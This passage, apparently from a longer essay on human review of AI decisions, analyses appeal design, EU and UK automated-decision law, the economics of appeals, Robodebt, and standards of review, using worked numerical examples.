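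Fees can discourage weak appeals, but their effect depends on whether winners get the money back. Suppose a motorist disputes a €50 penalty and an appeal costs €40. With a 70% chance of winning, the appeal saves the motorist €35 on average, which is less than the fee. If winners get a refund, the motorist loses the €40 only 30% of the time, at an average cost of €12, and the appeal is worth making. A motorist with a 30% chance of winning would still do better to pay the penalty, because the appeal would save €15 on average but cost €28 in fees. Baseball similarly lets a team keep its challenge if it was right.

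This reasoning assumes that people can judge their own chances and afford €40. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the first assumption, saying that the right design depends partly on whether potential appellants can assess the merits of their case. They also consider penalising frivolous appeals and rewarding successful ones. The reward would resemble the share of recovered money that a US law gives to people who report fraud against the government. It could make sense when a successful appeal exposes a fault that affects thousands of others, since they all benefit from the appellant's work.

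To limit the number of reviews, Cohen and colleagues also suggest that reviewers could choose which appeals to hear, as the US Supreme Court does. The comparison is awkward because someone who asks the Supreme Court for a hearing has normally had a human decision already, often two, while the claimant in a benefits case may have had none. Somebody also has to read the applications. If an office gave that job to an AI, the AI would decide whether a human should review its own verdict or another system's. For everyone it turned away, the result would be much the same as if AI had the final say.

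Free help, by contrast, makes contesting easier. Cohen and colleagues propose "appeal assistants", modelled on public defenders and legal aid, because poor and vulnerable people may find it harder to challenge a decision that seems authoritative. A language model could now do part of this job by explaining the refusal and drafting the objection. That would help people who find official letters hard to answer, but it could also push the contest rate well above the one in six at which the invented office's savings disappear.

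It also matters whether the decision takes effect while the appeal is pending. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards, partly because eligibility for those benefits didn't depend on financial need. Continuing payments during an appeal gives people a reason to appeal just to gain time, but stopping them means that some people lose their home before they win.

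The last choice is what the reviewer sees. An office that couldn't have reviewers record their own view of 10,000 files before opening the AI verdict might manage it for 600. But a reviewer on appeal knows that the AI decided against the claimant, because claimants who win have no reason to appeal. The office can hide the AI's reasons, and it can mix in some uncontested files so the reviewer is less sure of the verdict. Reviewing those files would also provide an audit.

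### The right to contest in EU law

Article 22(3) of the GDPR creates a right to this kind of review. When a company makes a significant decision solely by automated means, the person can obtain "human intervention on the part of the controller", express their point of view and contest the decision. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. Under Article 12, it must normally respond within a month, and it can't charge unless the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

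The right has two limits. First, it covers only automated decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. When EU or national law authorises the decision, as it may for taxes and benefits, that law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22(3) doesn't require those measures to include a human. Someone refused a bank loan therefore has a clearer right to a human under the GDPR than someone refused a benefit, although national law may provide an appeal. Second, the human works for the organisation whose system made the decision. Article 22(3) doesn't require an independent reviewer or suspend the decision during the review.

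In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It also wanted to settle a dispute about contracts by allowing an automated decision to count as "necessary" for a contract, such as a loan, even if a human could have made the decision. The proposal belongs to the data-protection half of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. That half has moved more slowly than the one on AI, which postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems.

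The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, resisted. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) an early compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, rewrote the article but kept the "right not to be subject" and moved the rights to human intervention and to contest up to its second paragraph. It put the point about contracts in a recital, an explanatory passage at the front of a law. Under that recital, an organisation is not prevented from automating a decision just because a human could also take it.

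Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, regrets the move because a recital can guide interpretation but doesn't bind as the article does. Barczentewicz, who favours looser rules, also objects that the draft gives the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, the job of specifying criteria under Article 22. The Board may well read the contract exception narrowly. If it reads the exception broadly, the reform's main effect would be to let more companies automate their first decisions and offer human review only when someone contests them.

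The May draft also let an organisation refuse a request to contest a decision, or charge for it, if it could demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention. One example in the recitals is using a right with the deliberate intention of burdening public authorities. This could become a problem for a campaign group that encouraged thousands of people to contest the same faulty system.

None of this is law yet, and the existing Article 22 applies until legislators agree. In June, a joint draft from two European Parliament committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks between the institutions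 can start only once Parliament has its own position, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl expects Parliament to have one in February 2027. In *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), the French human-rights league LDH and other groups were still urging legislators in November not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification.

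### The UK's version

The UK has already made a larger change. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A defines the terms, including the test of meaningful human involvement. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. For most other data, an organisation no longer needs a contract, consent or a specific law to automate a significant decision.

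The UK has made it easier to leave humans out of the first decision. In exchange, Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These duties apply whatever the reason for automating the decision, so they also cover decisions that a statute authorises, for which the EU's Article 22(3) does not guarantee human intervention.

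Article 22C sets no minimum period for contesting a decision, and it doesn't require the reviewer to be independent or the decision to be suspended. An organisation could satisfy it with a well-staffed appeals team or with an email address that one junior employee checks. Article 22D lets the government add safeguards by regulation or specify measures that don't count as adequate. It also lets the government define meaningful human involvement, and therefore which decisions need the safeguards.

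### Two levels of appeal for online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has much more detailed rules on appeals. It applies when an online platform removes a post or suspends an account. Platforms often automate these decisions because they make so many. Most of the disputes concern a private company's terms of service, so they differ from court cases, but a trader whose account is suspended can lose their income.

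Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the platform must first give reasons for its decision and disclose whether it used automation. Article 20 then gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and the platform can't decide complaints by automation alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. This avoids one weakness of benefit appeals, where nobody contests a claim that the system wrongly granted.

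Article 21 adds a second level of appeal by letting the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body should normally decide within 90 days. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. The user pays little or nothing, and if they lose, they don't have to cover the platform's costs unless they acted in clear bad faith. Cohen and colleagues mention this system as an example of a formal appeal outside the courts.

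People who use these routes often succeed. According to the European Commission, by early 2026 users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms had reversed about 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

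The higher rate at the second level doesn't prove that the platforms' own reviewers were careless. Users who go to an outside body have probably chosen their cases more carefully. Some bodies also rule for the user by default when the platform fails to hand over the disputed content, and those rulings tell us more about the platform's cooperation than about its original decision. Because users choose the body and platforms pay most of the fees, a body could also attract more business by often ruling for users. Certification is meant to prevent this, and a body that depended on the platforms' goodwill would be tempted to favor the platforms instead.

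The outside body at the second level also can't impose a binding settlement, a power people normally expect of an appeal. The platform must engage with it in good faith but may decline to follow its decision, and the user then has to go to court. An automated removal can therefore stay in force even after an independent human has found it wrong.

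## Errors that nobody contests

Reviewing only contested verdicts works well if wronged people object much more often than everyone else. If most wronged people stay silent, the AI's errors in their cases become final, and the office may not know about them.

### The economic case for appeals

The economic argument for appeals owes much to Steven Shavell's *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). Shavell asked why a legal system should spend money on appeals instead of on better trials. He answered that litigants often know when a court has made a mistake. If the victims of errors appeal more often than other losing parties, an appeals court can correct many errors while hearing only a small share of cases.

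Shavell restated the model's main condition in *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996). Only wronged people will appeal if

expected gain from appealing a wrong decision > cost of appealing > expected gain from appealing a correct decision

The state can charge a fee for appeals if they are so cheap that every losing party would file one, and subsidize them if they are too expensive even for people with a good case.

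Suppose reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong decisions they see and 10% of the correct ones, and an appeal costs €100 in fees and lost time. For a claim worth €500, an appeal is worth €400 on average to a wronged claimant and €50 to one who was correctly refused, so only wronged claimants have a financial reason to appeal. A €100 cost separates the two groups in this way only for claims worth between €125 and €1,000. Below that range, an appeal isn't worth the cost even for wronged claimants, and above it, everyone who loses has a reason to appeal. An office that decides both small claims, such as travel refunds, and large ones, such as disability pensions, would need more than one fee.

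The condition also assumes that people can judge their own case and afford to appeal. Shavell's 1995 article considers imperfect information and differences between litigants separately, and both are serious problems for benefit claims. People with money, confidence or a good adviser may be the ones who appeal, whether or not the decision was wrong.

A low contest rate can mean that the threat of appeal is deterring bad decisions. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that officials who expect an appeal will avoid the decisions that would provoke one. If a claimant is entitled to €500 and an appeal would cost them €80, an official who wants to pay less can go down to €420 before the claimant has a reason to appeal. In the simplest version of the model, this threat constrains officials enough that nobody ever appeals. It works less well in benefit cases,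 where usually only the claimant can appeal, so the threat doesn't discourage officials from paying too much.

The threat of reversal doesn't affect a computer program, so with AI verdicts it has to influence the agency that runs the program. In Shavell's model, when some appeals occur, a larger penalty for reversal leads to better decisions. An agency that loses an appeal and only cancels one debt suffers almost no penalty.

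### An example with 100,000 verdicts

An invented example shows how much the contest rate matters. An AI issues 100,000 verdicts, and 5,000 of them (5%) are wrong. Of these errors, 60% hurt the affected person, and the rest favour them, for instance by granting a benefit they shouldn't receive. Only 10% of the 3,000 wronged people appeal, and reviewers correct 80% of those 300 errors, or 240 in total.

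Alternatively, humans could review every verdict. They would have less time for each one, so they would catch only 30% of the errors, and they would wrongly change 0.5% of the correct verdicts. The table also includes an assumed 1,200 appeals against correct verdicts.

| | Humans review contested verdicts | Humans review every verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI verdicts | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Errors corrected | 240 | 1,500 |
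| Correct verdicts spoiled | Not counted | 475 |
| Errors remaining | 4,760 | 3,975 |
| Reviews needed | 1,500 | 100,000 |

Reviewing every verdict instead of only those appealed leaves 785 fewer errors but takes 98,500 more reviews. Reviewers who hear appeals correct 16 errors per 100 reviews, while those who review every verdict achieve a net reduction of about one.

The example leaves out errors that reviewers introduce on appeal. If reviewers wrongly changed 10% of the 1,200 correct verdicts, they would add 120 errors and halve the benefit of the appeals.

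The two designs leave the same number of errors when about 43% of wronged people appeal. At that rate, reviewers correct 1,025 errors on appeal, which equals the net gain from reviewing every decision. Even if every wronged person appealed, 2,600 errors would remain. Of these, 2,000 favour the people affected, who have no reason to contest them.

The 43% figure depends heavily on how many errors the routine reviewers catch. If they caught only 15%, appeals would do as well at a contest rate of about 11%. If they caught 60%, appeals could not do as well at any contest rate. An agency therefore needs to know both its contest rate and its reviewers' catch rate to choose between the designs.

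### Los Angeles debt cases

Few agencies measure how many errors their uncontested decisions contain. Worledge and her co-authors measured this for debt collection in Los Angeles, where defendants respond to only 6% of the lawsuits. When a defendant doesn't respond, the company that bought the debt can ask the court for a default judgment.

Worledge and colleagues audited 188 of these cases filed in 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted the judgment. Three trained law students checked each file against the legal requirements, and the researchers took the majority view. In 4% of the cases, the court should not have granted a judgment at all, for example because the company had sued too late or hadn't documented that it owned the debt. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32%, the company should have had to amend its papers first.

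These percentages don't show how many defendants owed nothing. A company that fails to prove that it owns a debt may still own it, and the researchers describe the faults behind the 32% as technical. But the fatal defects alone could add up to more than a thousand wrong judgments a year in Los Angeles, because the court receives as many as 30,000 such requests. A judgment can let the company take money from the defendant's wages.

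Court staff, not an AI, had reviewed the requests behind these judgments, spending an average of four minutes on a file of about 55 pages. The audit therefore shows both how many errors can go uncontested and how few a hurried reviewer may catch. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none, although six had fatal defects. Six cases are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. Reviewers who caught 30% of such defects, as in the invented example, would still miss all six about 12% of the time.

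The researchers' AI assistant might help a court find these errors without waiting for a defendant to contest them. In the experiment, 66 law students each had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 files, with up to ten minutes per file. Averaged across the requirements, students with the assistant judged correctly 5.3 percentage points more often than those without it. They also noticed 17 of the 18 requests for too much money, while the unassisted students noticed 11.

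The improvement on fatal defects was much smaller. Assisted students rejected 9 of the 11 defective files and unassisted students rejected 8. Both groups also rejected files that had no fatal defect, about 17 of 193 with the assistant and 35 without it. A court that approved every file would have made 11 mistakes on this question, fewer than either group.

Approving everything is still a poor policy, because the two kinds of mistake are not equally harmful. A company whose sound request is rejected can usually supply more evidence, while a defendant who has ignored the lawsuit may not learn about the judgment until money is deducted from their pay. The false alarms also matter less if a judge re-examines each file the reviewer rejects.

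Worledge and her co-authors found that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unassisted students had judged correctly. Students working for one evening may behave differently from staff who use the tool every day. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court, which should give better evidence on this.

### Denials of medical care

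The Los Angeles audit found errors by re-examining uncontested cases. Most published figures cover only contested cases, and the figures from Medicare Advantage are among the largest. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. They often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay.

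KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients or their representatives appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed. That is roughly 380,000 reversals, compared with about 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

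Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the figures don't separate those decisions from the ones staff made alone, so they can't show how often AI wrongly denies care. KFF also notes that the first request may have lacked the required documents, so some reversals may reflect new evidence, as with the British parking appeals.

The trend over time suggests that many of the denials nobody appealed were also mistaken, although the overturn rate can't be applied to them directly. The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and insurers still reversed more than eight in ten of the appealed denials every year. If good cases had been limited to the earlier appellants, the additional appeals should have succeeded less often. Changes in the treatments or insurers involved could also explain why the reversal rate stayed high.

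The share of patients with a winning case who actually appealed depends on how many of the unappealed denials would have been reversed. If 10% would have been, about half of these patients appealed, but if 50% would have been, only about one in six did. An insurer or regulator could estimate the figure by reviewing a random sample of unappealed denials, which would cost very little compared with processing 53 million requests.

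Appeal outcomes also vary widely between insurers. Kaiser's members appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51% of the time, while Centene reversed 95.5% of the denials that its members appealed. In the government-run part of Medicare, which requires prior authorization for far fewer services, only 28.7% of first-level appeals succeeded in 2022. Prior authorization therefore does not inevitably lead to a very high overturn rate, and a rate like Centene's is a good reason to re-examine the first decisions or the paperwork.

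### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a system's error affects hundreds of thousands of people and the agency treats every appeal as an isolated dispute. The scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and ended in June 2020. Its simple calculation would not count as AI by most definitions, but an AI system could make a similar mistake on the same scale.

The government wanted to recover welfare payments from people who had earned more than they reported. Entitlements depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held totals for longer periods. The Australian judge Kyrou (2024) explains in a speech, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, that the system divided the total evenly between the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

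For example, a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims benefits for the other half. The yearly total of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. The student correctly reports no income while on benefits, but the system calculates A$500 of undeclared income for each of those 13 fortnights. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, explained in Austaxpolicy that the method assumed stable earnings all year, which is unrealistic for many people on benefits.

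The department had compared tax and welfare data before, but officers used to investigate the most suspicious files themselves, and often asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the figure. If they didn't reply, or the department found their explanation unsatisfactory, it assumed they owed the money and added a 10% fee. It could take the debt out of their benefits or tax refund, or send debt collectors. Some of the people who didn't reply would have needed payslips from years earlier to do so.

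*Unraveling Robodebt* (Carney, 2023) puts the number of unlawful debts at 794,000, affecting about 526,000 people. Only 0.05% of the debts came before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard welfare appeals. The department treated the rarity of successful appeals as reassuring. A spokeswoman quoted by the website YourLifeChoices said the tribunal had set aside less than 0.1% of reviews that resulted in a debt.

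The overturn rate was misleading too. Hundreds of thousands of the programme's debts, though not all, relied on averaging, which was unlawful. The Australian Greens' *A third of appeals over robo-debts have debts aside by AAT* (2018) reports figures that the government gave to a Senate committee. Of the first 416 appeals that the tribunal decided, it set aside 141 debts (34%), varied 10 and left 265 unchanged. British motorists win about a third of their parking appeals, so the figure might have looked normal for a working system.

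Some tribunal members identified the legal problem early. Carney, a law professor who then sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. Kyrou, citing the official findings, writes that the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted it in about 114. According to the Canberra Times article *Like reading your own obituary*, the inquiry found that the 114 decisions had not considered the laws that might make averaging unlawful.

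The department never challenged its losses at the tribunal's second level, where hearings were adversarial and decisions were usually public. Its lawyers had found no grounds for a challenge, and one recommendation in May 2018 included a warning that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". First-level decisions were unpublished, and the department didn't mention the adverse ones in later cases. It cancelled the debts of people who won and went on averaging other people's incomes.

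Shavell's theory of deterrence helps explain why this was possible. So few debts reached the tribunal that the department could have lost every case and given up only 5 debts in 10,000. A public ruling against the method would have cost it far more, so it had a strong incentive to accept individual defeats quietly.

Poor communication inside the department made matters worse. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch admitted to not reading an important decision. The manager said that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, and a computer search for the word "averaging" would have been faster than reading them.

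The government used a similar tactic in the Federal Court. According to Carney, it wiped the debt in the first test case shortly before the hearing, which left the court with nothing to decide. A second case went ahead in November 2019 only because the government refused to pay interest on the money it had already taken. That court's ruling and a threatened class action led the government to end the scheme, according to IPAA Queensland's *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). The government repaid about A$746 million to 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.75 billion in debts.

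### Finding errors without a complaint

Random audits are the simplest way to find errors that nobody contests. In the example of 100,000 verdicts, an office could re-examine 1,000 files chosen at random and expect to find about 50 errors. It could then be fairly confident that the overall error rate was between 3.6% and 6.4%. An audit also reveals errors in people's favour, which appeals almost never do.

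The auditors have to investigate the facts and the law afresh. If they had only repeated Robodebt's calculations, they would have found the arithmetic correct. To be useful, they would have had to ask employers what they actually paid each fortnight, and ask a lawyer whether the department could legally use averages. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the official inquiry, recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also wanted agencies to make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

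Audits can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one verdict in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 files has a 37% chance of containing no example. Shavell also points out that audits deter bad decisions only if they take place, which costs money, while an appeal process can deter them just by existing. Penalties must also be large to deter an agency. If it gains €100 from each wrongful debt and auditors examine 2% of them, the practice stays profitable unless the agency loses more than €4,900 for each one they find.

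An office can also refer some decisions to a human automatically. It could select every decision that stops someone's main income, or every debt where the person hasn't replied. The second rule would have sent many Robodebt cases to an officer, who could have contacted the person's employer.

Automatic referral is efficient if the office can identify the riskier files. Suppose it refers 10,000 of the 100,000 verdicts, and these contain a quarter of the errors. Reviewers who have enough time to catch 60% of those errors, and who spoil 0.5% of the correct verdicts, would reduce the total number of errors by about 700. That is nearly three times as many as the appeals corrected, with a tenth of the reviews that full review requires. But a reviewer who gets four minutes per file, like the staff in Los Angeles, is unlikely to catch 60%. Somebody also has to check the selection rule against a random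 sample, because errors outside the referred group would otherwise go undetected.

### Making one appeal count for many

Far fewer people need to object when appeals are grouped. If each affected person has a 0.05% chance of bringing a case, as in Robodebt, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one challenge is 99% for a fault that affects 10,000 people and 39% for one that affects 1,000. Grouping is therefore most useful for widespread faults and does nothing for an isolated misreading of one person's file.

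Robodebt produced hundreds of challenges but lacked a way to turn a successful challenge into a correction for everyone. Kyrou described several reforms in the bill that became the Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024, which created a new tribunal. Tribunal leaders must look for systemic problems and report them to ministers. The tribunal's president can refer an important case to a senior panel, and most tribunal members must then consider the panel's decision in similar cases. The tribunal can also compel an agency to attend a hearing, and must publish decisions that have significant legal or policy implications.

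Kyrou believes that under these rules the tribunal would have acted against Robodebt by March 2017, more than three years before it ended. That seems plausible, because Carney's ruling would have been hard to keep quiet. Kyrou acknowledges that an agency could still settle a case on the claimant's terms to avoid a ruling from the senior panel. Even then, the president could report the problem to ministers and to the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body that the law revived.

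A published ruling helps future claimants more than past ones. People who have already paid may never hear about it, or may have missed the deadline for an appeal. A duty to reopen similar cases would require the agency to find these people and correct the decisions made about them without waiting for them to apply. The Royal Commission's 57 recommendations include better publication and internal reporting of tribunal decisions, but do not expressly include such a duty.

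Reopening old cases can be slow if the agency hasn't kept good records. HR Career's *Robo-remediation lingers* reports that staff had to identify each affected Robodebt by hand, because the programme had also used other methods of calculating income. If an office stores the evidence, the software version and the reasons for every AI decision, it can run a corrected system on the old files and send any case with a different result to a human. Having thousands of caseworkers reconsider all their decisions from the past five years would be much harder.

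The office would still have to decide which cases count as similar. That is easy when the fault is a formula such as averaging. But a language model might misread one kind of payslip in some files and read it correctly in others, so the office would need to check every file that contained that kind of payslip. An agency that has to pay for the corrections also has an incentive to define similar cases narrowly. A government may also change the law instead of repaying people. In *Robodebt architects get away scot-free*, the Australian Greens accuse the Australian government of changing the law retrospectively to legalise the collection of more than A$4 billion in other welfare debts.

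Reopening decisions could also harm people who never complained, since correcting the system might reveal that some of them were overpaid. Advice groups might hesitate to support one claimant's appeal if its success could create debts for thousands of others. A duty to reopen would probably work better if it excluded errors in a person's favour, at least where the person had given honest information and already spent the money.

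## How standards of review divide trust between AI and humans

When people contest an AI verdict, their chance of overturning it still depends on the standard of review. Under the loosest standard, a reviewer can replace the verdict just because they would have decided differently, while a strict one requires them to leave in place some verdicts they think are mistaken. An agency that picks a standard for its AI system is therefore choosing whether to trust the AI or the human reviewer when they disagree.

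### How appeal courts grade their respect

US federal appeals courts use three main standards of review, and a single lawsuit can involve all of them. Suppose a tenant sues a landlord over a leak. The trial judge finds that the tenant reported the leak in March, rules that a text message counts as the "written notice" the statute requires, and refuses the landlord's late request to call another witness. The landlord loses and appeals on every point.

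Whether a text message is written notice is a question of law, so the appeal judges review it *de novo*. They read the statute themselves and give no weight to the trial judge's reading. The March date is a finding of fact, which they change only for *clear error*, meaning the evidence leaves them firmly convinced the trial judge got it wrong. If the evidence would support either March or May, the finding stands, even if they would have chosen May. The refusal to hear the witness is a judgment call, which they review for *abuse of discretion*. They ask whether a reasonable judge could have refused, and step in if the trial judge applied the wrong legal test or ignored something important, such as the witness having been in hospital.

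Cohen and colleagues explain these differences by what each court is well placed to know. The trial judge watched the tenant and the landlord testify, while the appeal judges have only a transcript. Appeal judges have the advantage on pure questions of law. In *Salve Regina College v. Russell* (1991), the US Supreme Court noted that trial judges often must rule alone and quickly, while appeal judges sit in panels and have time to reflect on full legal arguments. On judgment calls, the trial judge has usually worked on the case for months, and the circumstances vary too much for an appeal court to reduce them to a rule.

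Courts also defer to save resources. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court held that appeal courts must review trial judges' factual findings only for clear error, even when the findings rest on documents, which appeal judges can read equally well. It reasoned that trial judges get good at finding facts through practice, and that a second full examination would use a lot of judicial resources and add little accuracy.

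Most of these reasons are claims about who is more likely to be right, but the need for uniform law is only partly one. An appeal court does have the advantage of seeing how several trial judges have read the same words. But even if neither reading is better, somebody has to settle whether a text message counts so that the answer is the same in every courtroom. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes for themselves even when an expert agency has a reasonable reading of its own, so expertise alone doesn't justify deference on questions of law.

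### Which reasons carry over to an AI

The best-known reason for deferring to findings of fact is that the trial judge watched the witnesses testify. That reason doesn't apply to an AI that decides from documents, since a human reviewer can read the same papers. Courts also defer because they assume that trial judges, who find facts every week, are good at it. An agency can measure how good an AI is by having experts independently decide a sample of the same files. Clear-error review of an AI's findings seems reasonable where such a test shows that the AI does better than the reviewers, and it should lapse when the vendor replaces the model. The AI may well pass the test, because it can go through a 900-page file without tiring, while a reviewer with one hour has to skip most of it.

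Cohen and colleagues propose something similar. If the question is only about accuracy, such as whether a doctor should take a closer look at a spot on an X-ray, they think AI may be better and a human might review its decision only for clear error. If the question is whether the model is unfair or its designers specified it badly, they suggest that humans could review the whole system *de novo*.

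The X-ray is a favourable example because a biopsy can later show who was right, whereas no later test will show whether the tenant reported the leak in March. Many findings of fact can be checked only against the opinions of other humans, so a claim that the AI is more accurate may just mean that it agrees more often with a panel of experts. Such agreement is useful evidence, but it is weaker than a biopsy result.

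A language model might answer legal questions more accurately than the reviewer, since the one in *Silicon Formalism* reached the correct outcome more often than judges did. If accuracy were the only reason for *de novo* review, that result would favour deferring to the model, at least where the law is settled. Where the law is unsettled, there is no established correct answer, so someone must have the authority to choose one. Legal systems give that authority to courts, and a model doesn't acquire it by predicting their decisions well.

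The argument from uniformity also changes. A single model that handled every tenancy dispute in a country might read "written notice" the same way each time, though language models sometimes change their answer when someone rephrases the question. If it consistently misread the phrase, it would repeat the mistake in every case. One careful human ruling, taking a few hours, could then correct thousands of verdicts, so fresh review of legal questions would be even more worthwhile than it is in ordinary courts.

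Deference on judgment calls is harder to justify. When an appeal court defers to a judge's refusal to hear a late witness, it respects a choice the law gave to that judge. If an AI refuses the witness, the reviewer would in effect be deferring to whoever configured the system, perhaps a vendor that tuned it to keep cases short. English courts also require officials with discretion to stay open to exceptional cases, and a system that rejected every late witness would break that rule.

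Fresh human review of judgment calls can lead to inconsistent outcomes, though, because people differ. In Virginia, for example, a low-risk offender's chance of avoiding prison or jail depended heavily on the judge. An AI that applied one policy to everybody would at least treat like cases alike. A sensible compromise is for a legislature or agency to publish the policy and for a human reviewer to decide afresh whether a case is exceptional.

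Cohen and colleagues most want human judgment on questions of fairness, but their own example suggests that the boundary between fairness and accuracy is uncertain. The hospital algorithm that used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need could have predicted costs very accurately, but its designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. A claimant seeking fresh review would call this fault unfair, while an agency seeking deference would call it a matter of accuracy. Appeal courts have the same trouble with questions that mix law and fact. In 2018 the US Supreme Court told them to ask whether such a question mainly requires legal or factual work. Offices that use AI would need a similar rule, and arguments about which standard applies would use up some of the time that deference is supposed to save.

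### When fresh human review lowers accuracy

Suppose an AI decides two-party disputes that each have two possible outcomes, and is right in 92% of them. A human who decides the same disputes afresh is right in 85%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the human is as likely to err on the disputes the AI got wrong as on those it got right.

In 1,000 disputes, both are right in 782 and both are wrong in 12. The AI alone is right in 138 (15% of its 920 correct verdicts), and the human alone is right in 68 (85% of the AI's 80 errors). They disagree in the remaining 206 disputes, and because there are only two outcomes, exactly one of them must be right each time:

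AI's share of the disagreements = 138 ÷ (138 + 68) = 67%

If the human's decision prevails whenever the human and the AI disagree, the number of correct outcomes falls from 920 to 850, because the human corrects 68 of the AI's errors but overturns 138 of its correct decisions.

People don't appeal at random, however. In 10,000 such disputes the AI makes 800 errors. Suppose appeals come from half of the 800 people who wrongly lost and from 600 of the 9,200 who rightly lost. The AI is then right in only 60% of the 1,000 appeals, while the human is still right in 85%. The AI alone is now right in 90 appeals and the human alone in 340, so the AI is right in about 21% of their disagreements. Letting the human prevail raises the number of correct outcomes from 600 to 850.

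The AI is as accurate as before, but its errors are more common among the cases that are appealed. Under these assumptions, the human should prevail whenever they are more accurate than the AI on the cases they review, regardless of the AI's overall accuracy. With these figures, the human is more accurate on those cases if wronged losers are at least about twice as likely to appeal as other losers. If they are no more likely to appeal, because money or confidence determines who does, the AI is right in 92% of appeals and fresh review makes outcomes worse.

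Clear-error review falls between the two extremes. Suppose the human overturns a verdict only when firmly convinced it is wrong, which happens in 60% of the disagreements where the human is right and 10% of those where the human is wrong. The table gives the number of correct outcomes per 1,000 cases.

| Who prevails in a disagreement | Disputes chosen at random | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| The AI, always | 920 | 600 |
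| The human, if firmly convinced (*clear error*) | 947 | 795 |
| The human, always (*de novo*) | 850 | 850 |

Clear-error review gives the best result for the random files, beating both the AI and the human working alone, but *de novo* review is better for appeals. An office that audits random files and also hears appeals might therefore need two standards for the same AI.

Clear-error review has an advantage only if people are right more often when they feel sure. In Green and Chen's bail experiment, the most confident workers did slightly worse than the rest. Experienced judges' confidence may be more reliable than online workers', but an office should test that before relying on it. If confidence doesn't predict accuracy, the strict standard only reduces human influence, preventing good corrections as well as bad ones.

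The human's 85% accuracy may not hold on appeal either. Contested cases are often harder, and if the human were right in only 55% of them, fresh review would again do harm. But new evidence can make a case easier, for example when an employer's letter confirms that a claimant lost their job.

The assumption that human and AI errors are independent is probably the least realistic. A forged payslip can fool both, and developers often train systems on past human decisions, which may teach the systems habitual human mistakes. Suppose the human is still right in 85% of disputes overall, but is wrong in three-quarters of the files that the AI gets wrong. In the 1,000 appeals, the human would then correct only 100 of the AI's 400 errors and overturn about 59 of its 600 correct verdicts. The 1,000 fresh decisions would raise the number of correct outcomes only from 600 to 641. A reviewer with different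 training or different sources might do better than a more accurate one who makes the same mistakes as the AI.

Anchoring also weakens fresh review. If the reviewer sees the AI verdict first and accepts it in half of the disagreements, regardless of who is right, the 1,000 appeals produce 725 correct outcomes instead of 850. The reviewer would be deferring to the AI in practice, even though the review would still formally be *de novo*.

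Courts already have procedures in which an objection triggers a fresh decision. In US federal courts, a district judge can ask a magistrate judge, who is more junior, to recommend how to rule on a motion. In *United States v. Dugan*, in the Eastern District of Wisconsin, a magistrate judge recommended against dismissing criminal charges. The defendant objected, which required the district judge to review the matter *de novo*. A party who doesn't object gives up the right to that review.

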